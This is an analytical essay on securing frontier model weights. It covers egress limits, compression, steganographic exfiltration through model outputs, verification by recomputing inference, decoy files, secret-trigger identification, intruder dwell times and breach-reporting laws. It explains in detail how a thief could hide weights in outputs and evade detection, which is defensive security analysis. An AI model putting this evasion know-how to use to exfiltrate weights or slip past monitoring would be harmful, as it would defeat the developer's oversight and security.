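*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post that accompanies the paper *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, which is also about the size of a frontier model's weights. Limiting outgoing data to 1 TB a day would therefore delay a thief by about one day.

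*Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the model reached that total between 18 November and 4 December, which is about 6 trillion tokens a day. The total combines the text customers sent with the text the model generated. If a tenth was output, as a commenter on the post assumes for such services, the model generated about 1.2 TB a day at two bytes per token.

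Greenblatt expected models to grow along with their traffic, and in the 2024 post imagined a future 100 TB model that wrote a short book for everyone on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through Google's model APIs had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October. At that rate, the APIs handle 800 trillion tokens in about 17 days, though much of that is probably input and it covers many models. But even Kimi K3 would take up only 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter. Greenblatt later wrote that a trend towards smaller models had made the strategy look somewhat less compelling.

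The developer can use compression too. Greenblatt proposed compressing the model's text before it leaves the protected network and restoring it outside, which allows a lower limit on outgoing data. In the post's experiments, a general language model losslessly compressed real chatbot conversations about fivefold. Adapters trained on particular subjects raised this to about tenfold. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly roughly doubled the compression on mathematics and coding problems, but customers would no longer get the original text.

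Suppose the hypothetical developer sends out 500 GB of text a day. That averages 5.8 MB per second, too much for a limit of 1 MB per second. Compressing the text tenfold lowers the average to 0.58 MB per second, which leaves some room for busy hours. The 23-day figure therefore already depends on this compression, and the thief's 16-fold compression more than cancels that gain.

The post also describes a much more extreme method. A small model outside the protected network drafts an answer, and the large model inside corrects it by answering ten yes-or-no questions. If this always worked, a thief would need about 250 days instead of one. But on harder tests it fixed only 7 to 38 per cent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, so it isn't ready for use.

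Weights could leave faster through images, sound and video than through text alone. Brown and colleagues model a thief who hides data inside ordinary-looking output (steganography). The thief controls 200,000 customer accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. Under these assumptions, stealing a model with 1.8 trillion parameters through text alone would take about 16 years, or six months with 32-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take four months without compression, or four days with it. The researchers suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so that the servers holding its weights can still have a strict limit on outgoing data.

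Readers of the post objected on LessWrong, an online forum, that somebody would surely notice if all of a company's requests failed for 24 hours while a thief used the whole connection. The author agreed, and replied that the limit is a backstop for when monitoring fails. A thief who took over only a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long.

The other objection was that a real limit has to be higher than average traffic to handle peaks. The author also accepted this, but expected the limit to stay within the same order of magnitude as the average. A developer can also allow short bursts while enforcing a hard daily cap. The minimum time should then be calculated from the daily cap and any burst the system allows at the start.

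### Checking answers by recomputing them

A thief who hides data in a model's answers has to change those answers, which the developer may be able to detect. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who fully controls the inference server and can alter everything it sends to customers. An outside accomplice poses as a customer, chooses the prompts and decodes the answers. The researchers ask how much data the pair could move without getting caught.

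A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the process and should get nearly the same answer.

The match isn't perfect because chips round their calculations slightly differently depending on how they group the work. In the experiments, these differences made more than one token possible at only about 2 per cent of positions. If an honest server could have produced any of *k* tokens at a position, an attacker can hide at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is one bit for two possible tokens and zero for one. Adding up these limits over an answer gives an upper limit on the data hidden in it, whatever method the attacker uses.

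In the proposed system, a trusted computer logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the answers and scores each token by how likely an honest server would be to produce it. Staff then investigate answers with too many unlikely tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chatbot prompts. On the largest model, an attacker who wanted to stay hidden could use less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

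The check takes fairly little compute. The verification server already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in one pass, typically three to ten times faster than generating them. It also needs to check only a sample of messages. If 1 per cent of messages contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such message, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100.

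False alarms could add more to the cost. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent of tokens, but the main text gives 0.01 per cent. The lower figure is probably intended, because the graphs plot the rate in per cent. If the server checked 12,460 answers of 500 tokens each, it would raise about 620 false alarms at 0.01 per cent and 62,000 at 1 per cent.

Results on a commercial service could be worse. When the researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, the answers split at about 5 per cent of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2 per cent for a Llama model on the researchers' own machines. More variation between untampered answers leaves more room for hidden data, and an attacker might also find prompts that produce unusually many splits. A developer should therefore measure the variation on its own servers instead of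 relying on the 0.5 per cent figure. The developer could also remove the variation, but that slows the model down and is difficult when the two servers use different chips.

The guarantee also fails if the attacker can tamper with the logs or the verification server, predict which answers it will check, or choose the seeds. Customers therefore shouldn't be able to set seeds.

### Fast, intermediate and slow leakage

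Verification doesn't stop data from leaving. It forces the thief to choose between leaking slowly and risking detection. Whether detection helps depends on how long the theft takes, and Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Fast leakage** is over before anyone can respond. For example, 10,000 servers might each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights at the same moment.
- **Intermediate leakage** takes days or weeks, so staff have time to notice it and step in.
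- **Slow leakage** takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth stealing.

The table applies this to the hypothetical developer, with its 500 GB of text a day.

| What the thief uses | Data per day | Time for 2 TB | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output, with no compression of the text | 500 GB | 4 days | 6 hours |
| Everything a limit of 1 MB per second allows | 86 GB | 23 days | 35 hours |
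| Only what verification would miss | 2.5 GB | 800 days | 50 days |

The gains from the limit and from verification don't multiply. Compressing the text reduces the number of bytes sent but leaves the tokens unchanged, so a patient thief can hide as much data in them as before. A thief who doesn't mind getting caught can ignore verification and send data as fast as the limit allows. The developer therefore needs both measures, and staff who can cut the connection within 35 hours.

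Slow leakage is less harmful because openly available models catch up. By the estimates discussed earlier, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by two to ten months. A thief who needed 800 days would finish long after anyone could download something as good, unless the model kept its lead in the dangerous capability for longer. The developer might also retire the model before then, leaving the thief with only part of the file. But a developer that relied on the 800-day figure would overestimate its security, because a thief who compressed the weights and started on release day would finish in 50 days, when the model was probably still ahead.

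A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *how would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, a summary of the verification paper, argued that training a new model might now be cheaper than extracting one through its answers. The commenter estimated that even without verification, extracting 1 TB would take 57 billion tokens and cost $1.4 million. This estimate seems to confuse bytes with bits, and the correct figures are about 455 billion tokens and $11 million.

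The correction strengthens the argument, but compression weakens it again. At the commenter's price of $25 per million tokens, extracting the hypothetical developer's 2 TB would cost about $23 million without verification and $4.5 billion with it. Compressing the weights 16-fold would reduce the cost with verification to about $280 million, close to the $300 million that the model might have cost to train. A thief who controls the server may also find a way to avoid paying.

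### What the calculation leaves out

The same commenter pointed out that servers also produce logs, where a thief who can run code on the servers can probably hide data to read later. The researchers agreed. They had focused on the model's answers because a developer can reduce logs but can't cap answers without breaking the service. They didn't know how small workable logs could be. If logs leave through a connection that the egress limit doesn't cover, the 23-day figure no longer holds.

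The calculation doesn't cover physical theft, and someone can carry a 2 TB drive out of a building in minutes. It also applies only to the servers behind the network limit, so the safety argument needs separate evidence that copies on a researcher's laptop, in a backup or at the cloud partner are secure.

Rinberg and colleagues note that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key. A key is typically 32 bytes long, so no practical egress limit would delay its theft.

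Smaller files also leave sooner. At 1 MB per second, the developer's 60 GB model takes about 17 hours to transfer without further compression, a 2 GB adapter takes 33 minutes, and a description of a training method would take seconds.

An intruder may not need to remove the weights. Greenblatt warns that someone who has taken over the servers could run the model there without monitoring. The egress limit would do little to prevent this, because the model's answers are much smaller than its weights.

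### Using the bound in a safety case

The hypothetical developer could write:

> An intruder who controls our inference servers and can send data out only through their network connections needs at least 35 hours to copy the released model.

This bound on time holds only under certain conditions. The safety case should list each condition, the evidence for it, and what happens to the bound if the condition fails.

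| Condition | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All connections together send at most 1 MB per second | Testers try to exceed the limit with a dummy file | Ten connections with separate limits of 1 MB per second would cut the time to 3.5 hours |
| Nobody can compress the weights more than 16-fold and keep the dangerous capability | The developer compresses its own model, retrains it and repeats the capability tests | At 160-fold, the time is 3.5 hours |
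| No encrypted copy is already outside | Records of backups and keys | Stealing the key takes less than a second |
| The intruder has no physical access and no other channel | Separate claims in the security case | The bound doesn't apply |

The bound can then support the estimate of theft probability. In the earlier example of an attack path, the developer gave a gang that had reached the weights a 10 per cent chance of getting them past the egress limit. Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for this chance. If the developer has the same chance *d* of stopping the theft each day, and the theft takes *T* days, then

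$$\text{chance that the thief finishes} = (1-d)^T$$

To keep the chance of a successful theft at 10 per cent, the developer needs a 9.5 per cent chance of stopping it each day if the transfer takes 23 days, but an 80 per cent daily chance if it takes 35 hours. Few developers could justify such a high figure without realistic exercises. The formula also treats *d* as fixed, although a thief who fills the whole connection is easier to notice than one who sends a little at a time.

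The developer should recalculate the bound whenever it raises the limit, for example to offer images, and whenever researchers publish a better compression method. Better compression can shorten the time needed to send the weights out, even if the developer's network has not changed.

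## Allowing for theft that nobody notices

Even a developer with a strict egress limit might lose its weights without finding out. Suppose that in January 2027 a thief copies the hypothetical developer's older model, whose safety case needs only a declared assumption about theft, and nobody notices. The classifiers still block the same share of test requests, and staff still close accounts. The head of security has no reason to revise the 6 per cent estimate, so the assumption stands until 4 December. A reviewer who checked every document would find nothing wrong, but the risk from this model is now 0.1 per cent a year, five times the developer's limit.

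A jailbreak can also go unnoticed for a while, but whoever uses it has to send requests to the developer's servers, which usually keep a record. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company caught several attacks on customers only by looking across many requests over time. It is moving towards keeping 30 days of data for its most capable models, partly for this reason. After a theft, the developer's logs contain at most traces of the copying, because the thief then uses the model on machines the developer can't see.

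### How much a quiet year proves

The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that the developer learns of a theft within a stated time, given that the theft happened. If *p* is the theft probability and the period ends without a genuine alarm, the chance that somebody has the weights is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the chance of a theft that the developer missed. The denominator adds the chance that there was no theft. If *p* is 10 per cent and the developer would notice half of all thefts, a year in which it notices none lowers the chance that the weights have been stolen to about 5 per cent. The chance falls to about 1 per cent if the developer would notice 90 per cent of thefts, but only to about 9 per cent if it would notice 10 per cent of them.

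The detection probability depends on the thief, so the developer should do this calculation for each class of attacker. The table uses the theft probabilities from the earlier risk estimate for the developer's current model and invented detection probabilities.

| Attacker | Theft probability | Detection probability | Chance of a theft after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 outsiders | 3% | 80% | 0.6% |
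| Own staff | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| OC4 | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| OC5 | 12% | 5% | 11% |

A year with no sign of theft is good evidence that criminals haven't taken the weights, but poor evidence that states haven't. Since most of the risk comes from states, the chance that at least one of the four has a copy falls only from about 30 to 24 per cent.

A record without detected thefts also covers only the past, and the chance that a theft has gone unnoticed grows with time. If there is a 10 per cent chance of theft each year and half of thefts are detected, the chance that somebody else has the weights is about 5 per cent after one year without a detected theft and about 15 per cent after three. A developer that cites a long clean record may therefore be less likely to have the only copy than it was at the start.

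Testers can measure part of *d* by taking a dummy file out of the network without warning the security staff. If they make 20 such attempts and the staff notice them all, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the staff would notice at least 86 per cent of thefts by the same methods. The result doesn't apply to methods the testers don't know.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports yearly on how long intruders go unnoticed. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been in the network for 14 days before anyone found out, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program for getting back into a network,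 lasted 393 days on average.

Even 14 days is nearly ten times the 35 hours a thief would need to send out the hypothetical developer's compressed weights at the egress limit. If the developer's security staff are no faster than this, they will usually discover a theft only after it is over.

A developer may not be the one who discovers a theft. In 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself. An outsider told it in 34 per cent, and the attacker told it in the remaining 14 per cent. Attackers announce themselves mostly to demand money, which is why they were the first to tell the victim in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. Someone who stole weights for private use would have no reason to tell the developer.

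These percentages cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so they aren't detection probabilities. Detection is worse than they suggest, by an unknown amount.

The figures can still give a rough upper limit on how strongly a year with no discovered theft counts as evidence against espionage. Suppose that a theft is equally likely at any time of year, that every theft is eventually discovered, and that the chance of discovery is the same each day, with half of thefts discovered within 122 days. By the end of the year, the developer would know about roughly 58 per cent of that year's thefts. If half of all thefts were never discovered and the rest were discovered at the same rate as before, it would know about only 29 per cent, and a year with no discovered theft would lower an estimated 10 per cent chance of theft to about 7 per cent.

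*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that hide on routers and VPN devices, which usually can't run the software companies use to detect intruders. This is partly why state groups stay hidden longer. From these devices, they can read passwords crossing the network without touching a laptop or a server. Some of their malware exists only in the device's memory but still survives restarts and standard clean-ups.

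Other intruders attack the layer of software that runs a company's virtual machines. From there they can copy a virtual disk without logging in to the machine that uses it, so that machine's logs don't record the theft. If a developer stored weights on such a disk, an intruder could steal them this way even if two people had to approve each login.

Intruders also wipe logs and disguise changes to files. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover an intrusion that began a year earlier, they can't tell how it started or what the intruder took. Mandiant warns that such a company may have to assume the worst case and disclose it. A developer that discovered an old intrusion near its weights would be in the same position.

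### Signs that could give a theft away

Network and access logs are the most direct evidence of theft, and they could reveal one in progress. (Recomputing the model's answers, as described in the previous section, also checks for data hidden in ordinary output.) But plenty of legitimate activity looks like theft in the logs. The hypothetical developer's software reads the weights whenever one of the 625 running copies restarts, so one extra read may not stand out.

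Software that flags everything unusual produces far more alarms than staff can review, so companies filter them. thezvi reports that a second stage in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine ones. A developer should therefore count only the alarms that staff see after the last filter when it measures its probability of detecting theft.

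Decoys produce fewer false alarms. A decoy is a file or password with no legitimate use, so any access to it is suspicious. The developer could put four 2 TB files of meaningless numbers next to the real weights, under equally plausible names. A thief who picked one file at random would set off an alarm four times in five. But an engineer, or a thief who had talked to one, would know which file to take.

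If a suspicious copy turns up later, the developer needs a way to recognise it. The forensic watermark discussed earlier works if somebody can get the copy's weights. If the copy is only available as an online service, a secret trigger is more useful. The developer trains its model to respond to a secret phrase with a particular answer that would otherwise be very unlikely, then sends the phrase to the service as an ordinary customer.

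A correct answer doesn't prove theft by itself, because the service might be passing its customers' questions to the developer's own model through an ordinary account. The developer can check this by searching its own logs for the phrase. A wrong answer is even weaker evidence that the model wasn't stolen, because the thief's retraining may have erased the response.

Both methods fail if the thief uses the model privately. The developer can't send the secret phrase to a model inside a foreign intelligence agency or examine its weights. It might find some of the model's output, such as a phishing email or malware, but the secret answer would appear there only if somebody had typed the secret phrase. So identification works best against thieves who publish or sell the model, who are also the easiest to notice without it.

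That leaves tips from outside, perhaps from a government agency that sees the weights on a foreign network or a member of a criminal group who talks. An agency may delay its warning or keep it vague to protect its source. A developer can also pay for information. In February, Anthropic wrote that it hires specialists to search hidden parts of the web for jailbreaks, black markets in jailbreaks and leaked API keys. The published list doesn't mention stolen weights, though part of the passage is redacted. The searches had found no privately traded universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic said it was hard to tell whether none existed or the searchers hadn't got into the right places. A search for stolen weights that found nothing would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

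A rival's sudden progress is the weakest sign of weight theft, because the rival may instead have trained on the outputs of the developer's model, stolen a method or made its own discovery. If such a jump is twice as likely after a theft as without one, it raises a 10 per cent chance of theft to 18 per cent. The developer should check its logs again, but an accusation would be premature.

### Would anyone notice a copy on sale?

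As described earlier, Anthropic's February argument about biological weapons relied partly on the company noticing any widely available stolen copy and shutting it down.

A service that sold access to the stolen model would attract attention if it had many customers, and a secret trigger could help identify it. Shutting it down would be harder. The developer can ask a cloud company to disconnect a service that runs on rented chips, but this won't help if the chips are in a country whose government refuses to cooperate, or if the thief has released the weights for download.

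The premise also provides little evidence about whether a theft has happened. Suppose a thief spreads the model in 20 per cent of cases, as in the earlier example, and the developer would notice 95 per cent of the copies that spread. Watching for copies then detects only 19 per cent of all thefts. If the chance of theft was initially 10 per cent, seeing no copy lowers it to 8.3 per cent. The developer can use this evidence to argue that no public copy exists, but not that the weights have not been stolen.

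### Eleven months without an alarm

The classifier gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, described earlier, shows how a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing, though no weights were involved. For eleven months, the flag that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so the logs looked the same as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

The February risk report came out during this period. Anthropic was already checking for such differences between platforms. It regularly sent identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds, and compared what each one blocked. The check did not cover the feedback platforms. Such a check can find faults only in the places its designers thought to look, and the same is true of monitoring for theft.

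In a footnote that The Next Web cites, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got hired by one of its vendors. To check whether anyone had, the company ran a model over every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

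Anthropic still raised its February rating from very low to low, because it thought other hidden failures were now more likely. thezvi describes two such failures. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had been misconfigured for several model generations before anyone noticed. In the evaluations where Anthropic's models broke into real systems, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before the company found out.

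A theft would be harder to discover and to put right. Nobody was trying to hide the classifier fault, and Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened from the contractors' transcripts and turn the classifiers back on. A thief would hold the best evidence of the theft and have every reason to conceal it, and the developer couldn't fix the problem by turning a safeguard back on. A theft could therefore go unnoticed for longer than eleven months.

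The gap also shows why a control and its alarm shouldn't depend on the same setting. Suppose a developer would normally detect 90 per cent of thefts, but there is a one in ten chance that its alarm isn't working. The detection probability drops to 81 per cent, and the chance that a theft took place during a year without alarms roughly doubles, from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent. An undetected theft is even more likely if the thief can disable the alarm. An administrator who can copy the weights should therefore not be able to turn off the logging, and the logs should go straight to a separate system that raises an alarm when they stop arriving.

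### Expiry dates and reasons to reopen the case

The developer can't renew a safety case just by changing the date, because the risk of undetected theft accumulates. The safety case for the older model holds as long as the chance that somebody has a copy stays below 11 per cent. With a 6 per cent risk of undetected theft each year, that chance reaches 11.6 per cent by the end of the second year.

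A good detection system gives the developer some more time. If the developer would notice half of all thefts, the chance that somebody already has the weights is about 3 per cent after a first year with no detected theft. Adding another year's risk brings it to 9 per cent, which is low enough for the developer to renew once. A second renewal would take it to nearly 12 per cent, which is too high. The developer would then need better evidence, or tests showing that freely available models had caught up and a stolen copy no longer added much risk.

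Some events should reopen the case before it expires. The earlier wording for the safety case already listed some of them. Undetected theft calls for several more:

- Somebody opens a decoy file or uses a decoy password.
- Logs from a system that can reach the weights stop, or turn out to have gaps.
- The developer discovers that a control was off, even if it finds no sign of misuse.
- Staff find an intruder anywhere in the network, however minor the malware looks.
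- A credible outsider reports a theft, or a suspicious service answers the secret phrase.
- Another developer discovers a fault that this developer might share.

The entry about minor malware makes sense because criminals increasingly divide the work, with one group breaking in and another doing the damage. Mandiant found that the median time before the first group handed over access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

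The developer should reopen the safety case without waiting for proof of theft. Suppose that somebody opens a decoy in 40 per cent of thefts, and that a curious employee opens one in 2 per cent of years without a theft. For the older model, a decoy alarm would then raise the estimated chance of theft from 6 to 56 per cent. That is far above 11 per cent, so the safety case no longer holds unless an investigation finds an innocent explanation.

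### The day somebody suspects a theft

The developer should write its plan in advance, because the people who need it will be short of time and may not be able to trust their own network. It might go like this:

1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs to a system the intruder can't reach before anyone restarts or cleans a server. Discuss the incident on separate phones and accounts, since an intruder may be reading the company's messages.
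2. **Work out what is missing.** Go through the asset table and mark every item the intruder could have reached. If the thief has only an encrypted copy, protecting the key may still prevent the worst.
3. **Close the route.** Cut the outgoing connections, replace passwords and keys, and check the routers and VPN devices. Test again some weeks later, because some malware survives the first clean-up.
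4. **Protect the next model.** Move its checkpoints away from any system the intruder may have reached, and pause training if that isn't possible.
5. **Limit the harm.** Strengthen the classifiers on the public service, because the thief can now practise jailbreaks in private. Warn the people whose defences still work, such as DNA suppliers. If the model is good at hacking, give defenders early access so that they can fix flaws first.
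6. **Correct the safety case.** Tell its owner, the chief executive and anyone outside the company who relies on it.

The plan should name a contact at each cloud partner and at the government agency responsible for computer security. File-hosting platforms need a way to recognise the weights if somebody uploads them. One named person should decide who else the developer tells, and when. An early public announcement warns other developers that use the same suppliers, but it also prompts the thief to hide and alerts potential buyers to the stolen weights.

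The law may not require the developer to tell anyone about a theft. *California SB 53* (2025) counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". (A separate category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, such as an attack that causes over a billion dollars of damage.) The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer that was certain a state had copied its weights, but knew of no harm, would have nothing to report as a critical safety incident.

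An earlier version of New York's law would have gone further. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes that version, which listed unauthorised access to the weights among the events a developer might have to report. The 72-hour deadline started when the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The legislature later amended the law. In the memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor wrote that the 72 hours would run from the "determination" that an incident had occurred. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, access to the weights now has to cause harm to be reportable. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

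The EU's code of practice is stricter, though it binds only the developers that sign it. It treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one has been harmed, and developers should submit a first report within five days of becoming aware of it.

| Rules | When theft of weights counts | First report | Theft nobody has noticed | Theft the developer only suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
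| California, SB 53 | If it causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | If it causes harm | 72 hours after determining that it happened | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Whenever it happens | 5 days after becoming aware | Not covered | Covered if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right |

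No reporting duty can cover a theft that the developer doesn't know about. Under the American laws, somebody also has to connect the injury to the stolen copy. If a thief uses the model privately to plan an attack, investigators may never learn that a model was involved. Both laws also share a training-compute threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In California it is 10²⁶ operations, and reporting the theft of a smaller model is optional, however dangerous the model is.

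One California rule could matter as soon as a developer suspects a theft. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that is unaware of a theft can reasonably repeat that its weights are secure, but would find that claim harder to defend just after a decoy alarm. The safe course is to report suspected thefts voluntarily and to stop citing the safety case until somebody has investigated.

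### An argument that assumes the theft

The developer can prepare for a theft it never discovers by writing a second, short version of the safety case that starts from the theft. It keeps only the claims that the theft test marked as surviving, and uses the risk after theft in place of the total. For the older model, it might read:

> If someone we cannot identify has had this model since 5 December 2026, our classifiers, account bans and power to withdraw the model do not affect that copy, though DNA suppliers still screen orders. We estimate the risk in that case at 0.1 per cent a year, five times our limit. We therefore rely on theft being unlikely, and our main case fails if the chance of it exceeds 11 per cent.

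This version fails, as it will for most models that need safeguards. It is still worth writing because it shows how much of the main case depends on the weights not having been stolen. It also points the developer to measures that would help even if they had been, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the next model or paying for better screening of DNA orders.

The second version can also prevent the opposite mistake, which is removing the public service's safeguards after a theft because they seem pointless. If the thief is a state that keeps the model to itself, novices still have no other way to reach it, so the classifiers protect against them as well as they did before. The developer should keep the classifiers running unless the stolen copy becomes public, and even then they would slow down anyone who didn't know where to find the copy.
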